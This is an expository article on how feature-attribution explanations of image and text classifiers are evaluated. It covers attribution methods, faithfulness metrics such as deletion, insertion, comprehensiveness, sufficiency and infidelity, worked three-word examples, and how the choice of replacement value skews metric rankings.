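# Evaluation metrics for feature-attribution explanations of classifiers

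## What a feature attribution is and what evaluating one means

A feature attribution is a list of scores that explains one prediction of a machine-learning model. Each score measures how much one feature of the input, such as a pixel, an image patch or a word, contributed to the prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives two typical uses: a clinician checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looks for the spurious feature behind an error. Both uses fail if the scores misdescribe the model. This is a practical concern because different methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one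 prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Evaluation metrics are meant to identify which of the conflicting attributions, if any, describes the model accurately.

### The class being explained

A classifier takes an input $x$ and returns one number for each class it can choose from. The raw numbers, which can take any real value, are the logits. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_c$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

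$$P_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest number. An attribution accounts for only one of these numbers, so whoever computes it must first pick a class, called the explained class. This is usually the predicted class, but it can be any other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran Google's Inception image network on a photo and got electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21) as the top three classes. They explained each class separately. The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for electric guitar highlighted the fretboard, which helps explain the error.

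Whether the class score is a logit or a probability matters because a probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose "guitar" and "dog" are the only classes and both have a logit of 3, so each has a probability of 0.5. If covering the dog lowers its logit to 0, the probability of "guitar" rises to 0.95 although its logit stays at 3. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits to generate images that represent a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the logits of the others. Evaluators still differ in which score they use. With either score, the class has to stay fixed when the model runs on altered inputs, as Shanklin and colleagues specify. If covering half the photo makes "dog" the top class, the evaluator still uses the score for "guitar".

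### From a vector to a heatmap or a few words

For an input with $d$ features, the attribution is a vector of scores $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$. Many methods produce signed scores. A positive score is usually read as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it, as explained in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). In a made-up medical example from Ribeiro and colleagues, "sneeze" and "headache" count towards a prediction of flu and "no fatigue" counts against it.

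A heatmap displays the vector by colouring each pixel according to its score. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so the attribution does too, and these must first be merged into one score. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude among the three, while Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, take the average. The two rules can rank the pixels of the same image quite differently. For example, a pixel with channel scores of 6, −6 and 0 gets a 6 under the first rule and a 0 under the second.

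Most people read only the top of the ranking. The top-k features are the $k$ features with the highest scores, and for text they form a short list of keywords. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people at most six words per explanation in one of their user studies, and for photos they kept ten patches and greyed out the rest. Cutting the list discards every feature below rank $k$ and the differences in score among the features that remain. Two attributions with very different scores can therefore share the same top six words. A metric computed only on those six words cannot distinguish the two attributions, and a good result on it is no evidence about the rest of the list.

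### Where the scores come from

The oldest approach for deep networks uses the gradient. In a linear model, the weight on a pixel tells you how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights. Writing $s_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$, whether logit or probability, the gradient attribution of Simonyan and colleagues is

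$$\phi_i = \left| \frac{\partial s_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A single backward pass through the network computes all the scores, but a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a one-feature model, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, at $x = 1$. Raising the feature from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, but the curve has flattened by that point, so the gradient is about 0.034 and the model's only feature looks nearly irrelevant.

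Integrated gradients repair this by adding up gradients along the way. The method, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. It follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

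The scores then add up to $s_c(x) - s_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In the one-feature model above, the feature gets the full 0.993. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to get within 5% of the integral.

Occlusion dispenses with gradients. You cover part of the input, run the model again and record how far the class score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with portions of an image, and the version for text leaves out one word at a time. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the input with the patch or word $p$ replaced by something neutral, then

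$$\phi_p = s_c(x) - s_c(x_{\setminus p})$$

Scoring each word by how much the prediction changes when that word is deleted fails when words are redundant. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful" and either would be enough for a negative verdict, deleting one changes nothing, so both words score zero. Ribeiro and colleagues saw something similar when they explained decision trees by greedily removing words one by one. Single deletions often had no effect on the prediction, and the procedure missed many of the words the trees used.

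LIME hides many random subsets of the features and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model, whose coefficients are the attribution, giving more weight to samples that resemble the original input and limiting the fit to a fixed number of features. For images, the features are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, because fitting a coefficient for every pixel would take too many samples. LIME has to run the model many times, which took about ten minutes per image for Inception in 2016, and the result depends on which samples count as "near" the original.

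SHAP also hides subsets of features, but it divides the credit by a rule from game theory. If the features are added one at a time, each addition changes the score by some amount. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. In the review with two redundant words, each word comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit, whereas occlusion gave both none. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that for a given way of representing missing features, Shapley values are the only additive attribution that satisfies three conditions they consider desirable. Calculating the values exactly requires up to $2^d$ subsets, so SHAP estimates them, for instance with a regression like LIME's that weights the samples in a particular way.

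Class activation maps are built from activations inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces many grids of activations, each responding to a different pattern and still laid out like the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each grid by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to it, adds the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. This gives a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network in the paper, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. On a photo of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. The maps looked much like occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation.

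Relevance propagation starts with the class score at the output and redistributes it backward, layer by layer. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and keeps the total constant all the way to the pixels. A constant total is not enough to make the pixel scores meaningful. Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing the score preserve the total, including a useless one in which every pixel's score has the same sign as the prediction. The method also works on text. *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017) describes a separate score per input variable for each possible target class.

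### Why there is no answer key

Attribution methods are hard to evaluate because, as Gevaert and colleagues note, no set of "perfect" attribution scores is available to compare against. This is true at least for models trained on natural photos or text. The labels in a photo dataset, for example, record what is in each photo but not which pixels the network used to recognise it.

Inspecting every weight of a network doesn't settle which attribution is correct, because an attribution reduces a complicated function to one number per feature, and there is more than one legitimate way to do that. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) give each feature a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. Both results are right, because the first describes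 what happens when both features go from absent to present, and the second describes changing only $x_2$. Part of the difficulty, then, is that "the correct attribution" has no meaning until someone chooses what counts as an absent feature.

Very simple models are an exception, because we can know which features they use. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence about LIME on small models of book and DVD reviews, but it is harder to say how far it applies to deep networks, which are the models people most want explained.

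Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, and Gevaert and colleagues sort these tests into three kinds. Researchers can ask people whether explanations make sense or help them. They can state axioms, such as completeness, and prove that a method satisfies them. Or they can alter the input and measure whether the model's output changes as the attribution implies it should, as deletion and insertion scores do.

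Axioms are appealing because a method can be proved to satisfy them. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to them because they could not tell whether a bad experimental result came from altering the data, from the model or from the attribution method. If you black out the ten top pixels and the class score collapses, the pixels may have mattered, or the network may never have seen an image with ten black dots in it. That objection is sound, and it applies to most of the metrics in use today. Axioms don't remove the need for experiments, however. Several methods can satisfy the same axioms and still produce different attributions for the same prediction, as integrated gradients did above when only the baseline changed, so evaluation still requires examining what the model does.

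### Faithfulness and plausibility

Asking people to judge explanations can confuse two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which evaluations usually measure by how well it matches what people would highlight themselves. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness more modestly, as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. This is the version that metrics can measure, since anyone can run a model on altered inputs and observe its behaviour.

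Ribeiro and colleagues built a case in which the two properties conflict. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. When it misclassifies a husky in the snow as a wolf, a faithful heatmap has to highlight the snow and not the dog. That heatmap looks wrong to someone who expects it to show the features that distinguish a wolf.

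The heatmap that highlighted the snow was also the useful one. The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A metric that rewards overlap with the animal's outline would have scored these explanations near zero and given the highest score to a map of the husky's face, which had no bearing on the prediction.

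*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further. It advises never using plausibility as the sole measure and claims that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. The advice seems right, but the claim is too strong, because a strange-looking heatmap may reveal a strange model or may just be a bad heatmap, and you can't tell which by looking at it. The wolf case is clear only because the researchers had rigged the classifier and knew what it had learned.

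The opposite combination, a plausible but unfaithful explanation, does more damage. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest it may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences. US lenders, for example, must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. An applicant given a sensible-sounding reason that played no part in the model's output will fix the wrong thing, and nobody has cause to check the explanation.

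### What an evaluator has to do

Testing faithfulness takes a series of decisions, and the early ones limit what the evaluator can learn from the later ones. The evaluator first chooses a score, which is a rule for turning the model's responses into a number, and then decides how to remove a feature. A pixel cannot simply be missing, so the evaluator must replace it, perhaps with black or a blur. In text, a mask token can replace a word. The evaluator can then compare explanation methods. The comparison should include search-based explanations, which are found by trying candidate feature sets and keeping the one that scores best, because they indicate how good a score is possible.

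A very good score is then a reason for suspicion as well as confidence, because it may come from the model's reaction to odd-looking inputs and have little to do with the original prediction. The evaluator has to check that the score reflects the quality of the attribution. Another check is to change the class being explained and see whether the attribution changes too. If the map for "Labrador" is the same as the map for "guitar", it explains neither. The evaluator can then test the attribution method on models with a planted ground truth, such as the snow, where the right answer is known. These checks produce several scores, which often rank different methods highest. Finally, the evaluator has to decide which score fits the purpose of the explanation, and report the class, the replacement value and the other choices along with the result.

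## Scoring a ranking by removing and restoring features

If an attribution ranks the features correctly, removing the top ones should lower the class score quickly, and restoring them to an empty input should raise it quickly. Most faithfulness metrics are based on this expectation. They differ in which features they remove or restore first, how many steps they count and how they summarize the curve of scores as one number. These details can change which attribution ranks best.

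In this section, $s(x)$ is the score of the explained class, $x_{-k}$ is the input without its top-k features, and $x_{+k}$ is the input with only those features. If the input has $d$ features, $x_{-0}$ and $x_{+d}$ are both the intact input, and $x_{-d}$ and $x_{+0}$ are both empty.

### Pixel flipping

Pixel flipping began with Bach and colleagues, who inverted the pixels of binary images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photos. They divide a photo into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by the heatmap. They fill the top square with random colours, run the network and record the class score, then do the same to the next square without restoring the previous one. After $L$ squares, the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop in the class score:

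$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(s(x)-s(x_{-k})\big)$$

They then average this over all the photos. A larger AOPC is better, because it means the score fell early.

Samek and colleagues replaced only the first 100 squares, 15.7% of each photo, and repeated the process ten times to even out the random colours. They also ran it with the squares in random order. That comparison matters because a network's confidence falls as a photo fills with noise, whichever squares are replaced first. Across three sets of 5,040 photos, relevance propagation had the largest AOPC. On one of the sets, gradient heatmaps did worse than random order. All five researchers had helped develop relevance propagation, but the metric does not depend on how that method divides up the score.

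An evaluator can also remove the least relevant features first, in which case a good ranking keeps the score high for as long as possible. The gap between this curve and the curve from removing the most relevant features first tests both ends of the ranking.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, measure the area under the curve instead of the area over it. For the deletion score, they black out pixels in batches, most important first, until nothing is left, and plot the class probability against the fraction removed. If $h_i$ is the probability after $i$ of $n$ batches, the trapezoid rule gives

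$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

A lower deletion score is better. For the insertion score, the original pixels are restored in the same order to a blurred copy of the photo, and the area is calculated in the same way. A higher insertion score is better.

RISE, the attribution method introduced in the paper of the same name, averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked photo. On ResNet50, an image classifier from 2015, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. LIME had 0.122 and 0.694, Grad-CAM 0.123 and 0.677, and occlusion with a sliding window 0.142 and 0.662. The four methods rank in the same order on both scores here, but the two rankings can differ.

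*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes a systematic reason why deletion and insertion scores can rank maps differently. Sharply focused maps tend to do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they bring in more of the secondary evidence. The paper argues for deletion because it tests inputs close to the original photo, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. This argument is fair, but it applies best to evaluations that stop early, because a full deletion curve also ends at a blank photo.

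### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The equivalent pair for text comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. If $r$ is the set of words an explanation selects, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(r)$$

High comprehensiveness means that the model lost confidence without the selected words. Low sufficiency means that those words alone were nearly enough to maintain its confidence, so a lower score is better, despite the confusing name. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text. For example, LIME's sufficiency averaged −0.154 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

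An attribution ranks words without selecting any, so someone has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues first set it at the average number of words that people had marked in that dataset. They then proposed averaging the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and called this AOPC as well. On film reviews, the average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random rankings. The attention weights nevertheless matched the human markings better than LIME's rankings did.

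Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, remove one word at a time until none are left:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\big(s(x)-s(x_{-k})\big), \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\big(s(x)-s(x_{+k})\big)$$

Here $\kappa$ is comprehensiveness and $\sigma$ is sufficiency. Yet another version, from Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, leaves out the step where nothing has changed. Papers therefore report different quantities under the same names:

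| Source | Steps in the average | Divisor | Where removal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | 0 to 100 | 101 | 15.7% of the photo |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | whole curve | area under the curve | all pixels |
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0 to 5 | 6 | half the words |
| Zhou and Shah | 0 to $d$ | $d+1$ | all words |
| Edin and colleagues | 1 to $d$ | $d$ | all words |
| Gevaert and colleagues | 1 to $L$ | $L$ | at most 15% of pixels |

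The divisor matters little for a photo with thousands of pixels, but it changes comprehensiveness by a third for a three-word text. The stopping point can matter for any input. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that insertion and deletion usually run through all the pixels, but some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them.

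### A three-word example

Suppose a sentiment model reads a review with three words: G ("great"), S ("superb") and F ("film"). Its score for "positive" depends on which words are present:

| Words present | GSF | GS | GF | SF | G | S | F | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Either "great" or "superb" is nearly enough for a confident prediction, while "film" alone favors neither class. Because "great" and "superb" are redundant, occlusion scores "film" at 0.05, "superb" at 0.02 and "great" at 0.01, ranking the only neutral word first.

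Removing words in the order F, S, G produces scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.50. The drops are 0, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.45, and their average over four steps, the comprehensiveness, is 0.1425. Restoring the words in the same order produces 0.50, 0.50, 0.94 and 0.95, which leaves gaps of 0.45, 0.45, 0.01 and 0, so the sufficiency is 0.2275. The same arithmetic for all six orders gives the following table, where the last column is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, a combined score that Zhou and Shah use:

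| Order | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, S, G | 0.1425 | 0.2275 | −0.0850 |
| F, G, S | 0.1475 | 0.2300 | −0.0825 |
| S, F, G | 0.1350 | 0.1375 | −0.0025 |
| G, F, S | 0.1375 | 0.1350 | 0.0025 |
| S, G, F | 0.2300 | 0.1475 | 0.0825 |
| G, S, F | 0.2275 | 0.1425 | 0.0850 |

On the combined score, occlusion's order is the worst of the six and its reverse is the best. But if the evaluator stops after removing one word, occlusion's order is best, since removing F lowers the classifier's score by 0.05 and removing G lowers it by only 0.01. No order is best on both metrics. Comprehensiveness is highest for S, G, F, which removes both sentiment words first. Sufficiency is lowest for G, F, S, because once G is restored, adding F raises the classifier's score more than adding S.

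When deletion and insertion both start from the most important feature, they run the model on different inputs, apart from the intact and empty ones. With the order F, S, G, deletion runs the model on GS and then on G, while insertion runs it on F and then on SF. Insertion reverses deletion if it starts from the least important feature instead, because adding G, then S, then F runs the model on G and then on GS. This is why the comprehensiveness of each order in the table equals the sufficiency of the reverse order.

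Gevaert and colleagues state that inserting the most relevant features first gives the same score as deleting the least relevant first, provided that the evaluator goes through all the features. The catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also treats the two as equivalent. The scores are identical only under two further conditions. Both curves must use the same replacement value, which rules out Petsiuk and colleagues' mix of black and blur. Both averages must also weight the two endpoints equally, which Gevaert and colleagues' formulas don't do because they start at step 1. For the order F, S, G, their formulas give 0.797 for insertion and 0.647 for the corresponding deletion. The difference is always $(s(x)-s(x_{-d}))/d$, which is negligible for a photo but not for a short text.

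### Counting how soon the prediction flips

The class score can hold steady while a rival class overtakes it. Gevaert and colleagues give this as their reason for also recording when the predicted class changes. If $g(x)$ is the predicted class, the two usual decision-flip metrics are

$$\text{top-word flip} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g(x_{-1}) \neq g(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{fraction to flip} = \frac{1}{d}\min\{k : g(x_{-k}) \neq g(x)\}$$

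A better ranking has a higher top-word flip, averaged over many texts, and a lower fraction to flip, which Zhou and Shah set to 1 if the prediction never changes. Gevaert and colleagues add an insertion version, the smallest number of top features needed to restore the original prediction.

Flip metrics are easy to interpret, but they discard a lot of information. In the three-word review, the score for "positive" never goes below 0.50, so if a tie doesn't count as a flip, all six orders get the worst possible result on both metrics, even though their comprehensiveness varies from 0.135 to 0.23.

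Zhou and Shah claim that occlusion is optimal for the top-word flip. Their proof is that occlusion gives the highest rank to the word whose removal changes the score most, and that this word is therefore the most likely to flip the prediction. The claim is correct when there are two classes and the score is the probability of the predicted class. The prediction flips when that probability falls below 0.5, so if removing any single word flips it, removing the word that causes the largest drop does too.

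With three classes the claim can fail. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.50. Removing word A lowers it to 0.40 and leaves the two rivals at 0.30 each, so the prediction stays the same. Removing word B lowers it only to 0.45 but raises one rival to 0.46, so the prediction flips. Occlusion puts A first and scores 0, while a ranking with B first scores 1. Applying occlusion to the margin between the predicted class and its strongest rival fixes this. The margin is 0.10 after removing A and −0.01 after removing B, so B comes first. Logits need the same fix even with two classes, because the drop in one logit does not determine the change in the other. Zhou and Shah's experiments are unaffected because they used a two-class sentiment model.

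### Correlating scores with single removals

Deletion rank correlation removes each word separately and puts it back before removing the next. It is the Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings and ranges from −1 to 1, between the attribution scores and the resulting drops:

$$\rho\big((\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d),\;(s(x)-s(x_{\setminus 1}),\dots,s(x)-s(x_{\setminus d}))\big)$$

Zhou and Shah point out that occlusion is optimal for this metric as well, and here their proof holds for any number of classes. The correlation is 1 because occlusion scores are the drops themselves. An evaluator who uses this metric has in effect assumed that occlusion is the right answer. In the three-word review, occlusion's order scores 1 and G, S, F scores −1, whereas comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two orders the other way around. Their ranking is better justified here, since they include inputs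 where both redundant words are removed.

Insertion rank correlation starts from an empty text, adds the words from least to most important, and measures whether the class score rises at every step. The order F, S, G gets 1 and G, S, F gets 0.95. Almost any order does well in this example because adding a word never lowers the class score.

### Testing the values as well as the order

All the metrics above depend only on the order of the features. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two attributions for three features, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). Their deletion curves are identical, even though only the second assigns the third feature far more importance than the others.

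Infidelity does test the values. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced it, and Shanklin and colleagues describe the idea as reading the attribution as a prediction of how much the score will change. If $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

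Lower values are better. For text, $I$ can have a 1 for each removed word and a 0 for each remaining word, so $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of the removed words' scores. In the three-word review, occlusion predicts that removing both G and S will lower the classifier's output by 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, but the actual drop is 0.45.

Shapley values, which average each word's effect over all orders, do better on that removal and worse on others. The two right-hand columns below give the infidelity when the evaluator removes one word at random, and when the evaluator removes any of the seven possible combinations with equal probability:

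| Attribution | G | S | F | One word removed | Any combination removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Shapley values | 0.208 | 0.203 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.018 |

The choice of removals determines which attribution gets the best infidelity score. The 2019 paper showed that many existing attributions are optimal for some particular choice of $I$. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the evaluator reports how $I$ was drawn and why those changes are the relevant ones.

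Doubling every attribution score leaves a deletion curve unchanged but alters infidelity, which is a problem for methods whose scores have no natural unit. Gevaert and colleagues first multiply the scores by the constant that minimizes infidelity. This makes methods comparable but ignores errors in the overall size of the scores.

A related metric, Sensitivity-n, removes random sets of $n$ features and correlates the drop in the model's output with the sum of the removed features' attribution scores. It was originally a requirement that the drop equal the sum. Edin and colleagues show why no attribution can always meet this requirement. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present, removing one changes nothing, so each score must be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores must also add up to 1.

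### Two refinements

*A Dual-Perspective Approach* proposes two metrics that use the attribution values without treating them as predictions of a drop. Soundness is the share of the total attribution assigned to features the model can use to predict. If only the third feature is predictive, the attributions (1, 2, 3) have a soundness of 0.5, and (1, 1.1, 100) have a soundness of 0.98. Completeness is the share of the model's predictive information that lies in features with a positive attribution. It is unrelated to the property of the same name in integrated gradients.

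Nobody knows which features are predictive, so Li and colleagues infer this from the model's accuracy. To measure soundness, they reveal the features of every image in a dataset in batches, highest attribution first. If a batch raises accuracy by less than a set threshold, they count its attribution as misplaced. This procedure handles redundant features poorly. In text, for example, revealing "superb" will hardly improve accuracy once "great" is visible, so the attribution on "superb" looks misplaced even though that word alone would have been enough for the prediction.

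*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces a metric of the same name to address a mismatch between gradients and feature removal. A gradient predicts how the score changes if a feature increases slightly, but removing a feature may raise or lower its value, depending on the replacement. Suppose a credit model's score rises with income, and the evaluator replaces a low income with the average. The score goes up, as the gradient predicted, but an ordinary deletion curve counts this against the gradient for ranking income highly.

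The remedy is to multiply the change in score at each step by two signs. If step $t$ changes feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, then

$$\text{DPC}_t = \operatorname{sign}(\phi_i)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\cdot\big(s(x^{(t)})-s(x^{(t-1)})\big)$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the input after $t$ steps. The product is positive whenever the score moves in the direction the attribution implies. The final metric is the area between the curves for the two removal orders, with early steps weighted more heavily.

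Iselborn and colleagues tested 4,744 explanations of models for credit data and photos of skin lesions. On linear models, where the gradient gives the exact effect of a small change, the undirected metric scored the gradient barely better than random scores. They also wanted a metric that needed less computation. Infidelity can test gradients too, but it needs random samples, and they used 640 model runs per explanation to get stable values. The directed metric took 40 runs, was eight to ten times faster and gave the same answer every time. It helped gradient-like methods less on images than on credit data. It also uses mainly the order and signs of the scores, so it can't replace infidelity when their sizes matter.

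### Comparing across models and inputs

A comprehensiveness of 0.25 may be excellent for one model and poor for another. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four features, each with an output of 1 when all the features are present. One has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights are the correct attribution for both models, but the first gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and the second 0.90, because the second loses most of its output when a single feature is removed.

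Interactions between features also affect how the score falls. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, the score stays high until both are removed, but if both are needed, it drops sharply at the first removal. The score can therefore fall differently for two inputs to the same model, and their starting scores matter too. If the empty text scores 0.50, a text that starts at 0.55 falls by only 0.05 overall, while one that starts at 0.95 falls by 0.45.

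One simple adjustment, which DFKI lists among the common variants, is to report the relative drop instead of the raw one. This helps with different starting scores but not with different interactions. Edin and colleagues instead rescale each result between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of the features could achieve for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

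In the three-word review, comprehensiveness ranges from 0.135 to 0.23. Rescaling this range to run from 0 to 1 changes occlusion's score from 0.1425 to 0.08 and the reverse order's from 0.2275 to 0.97. Dividing by three steps instead of four would not change the rescaled scores, because the divisor cancels.

Finding the two limits exactly requires trying all $d!$ orders, which is feasible for about a dozen words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a search that builds the order word by word and keeps only the most promising candidates. For BERT, a 2018 language model, the search took about a minute for 100 words and ten minutes for 512 tokens. Texts from one news dataset needed 200 times as many candidates as the others before the limits stopped changing.

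The limits varied widely in practice. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Normalising changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. On the news dataset, the rank correlation between the models' comprehensiveness before and after normalising was only 0.25, compared with 0.90 for attribution methods applied to the same model. This difference follows from the formula, which rescales every method's result for a single input in the same way, so the methods' order can change only through averaging over inputs.

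Edin and colleagues therefore recommend normalising scores except when ranking methods on a single model. They count eleven published studies that compared raw scores across models. Normalised scores still need interpretation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa combines words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions, but they did not test this.

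## Choosing what takes the place of a removed feature

Every score that removes features depends on the replacement value, which is whatever the evaluator puts where a feature was. No replacement is neutral, and each common one has a known weakness:

| Input | Replacement | What the evaluator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Black | sets the pixels to zero | barely changes dark pixels |
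| Image | Mean colour | uses the average colour | leaves a patch with a visible outline |
| Image | Blur | smooths the region | keeps coarse shapes and colours |
| Image | Noise | adds or substitutes random values | creates textures that photos don't have |
| Image | Inpainting | has a generative model fill the gap | can put the evidence back |
| Text | Deletion | closes the gap | joins words that didn't belong together |
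| Text | Mask token | inserts a placeholder symbol | may be missing from the classifier's training data |
| Text | Zero embedding | sets the numbers that represent the word to zero | corresponds to no word |
| Text | Attention mask | stops the model from drawing on that position | works only in transformers |
| Text | Sampled substitute | averages predictions over words a language model proposes | is slow, and a substitute can be evidence too |

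### How a replacement favours some attributions

Replacing pixels with black changes bright ones a lot and dark ones hardly at all. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, give the example of a dark dog. Blacking out the dog barely alters the photo, so explanations that score well on a test that removes pixels this way often leave the dog out.

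A linear model shows the size of the effect. If $w_i$ is the weight on pixel $i$ and $r$ is the replacement value, removing the pixel lowers the class score by

$$s(x)-s(x_{\setminus i}) = w_i\,(x_i - r)$$

Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A pixel on the dog has a brightness of 0.1 and a weight of −3, because darkness is evidence for this dog. A pixel in the sky has a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 1. With a black replacement, removing the sky pixel lowers the score by 0.9, while removing the dog pixel raises it by 0.3. With a white replacement, removing the dog pixel lowers the score by 2.7, while removing the sky pixel raises it by 0.1. The replacement color changes which pixel appears more important, even though the model and the photo are the same in both tests.

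In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that for linear models the replacement also determines which attribution method gets the best deletion score. When removed features are replaced with zero, the best methods are integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input. With uniform noise, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. However, their definition adds noise between 0 and 1, which raises the model's score wherever the weight is positive, so ranking by the signed gradient lowers that score fastest only if the noise is subtracted instead.

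Deep networks show the same instability. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. They used ResNet50 and 11 replacements, including noise, single colours, shuffled neighbourhoods and filtered versions of the photo. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, both with ResNet50 and with a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. A researcher could therefore try to improve a method's ranking by looking for a replacement that favours it.

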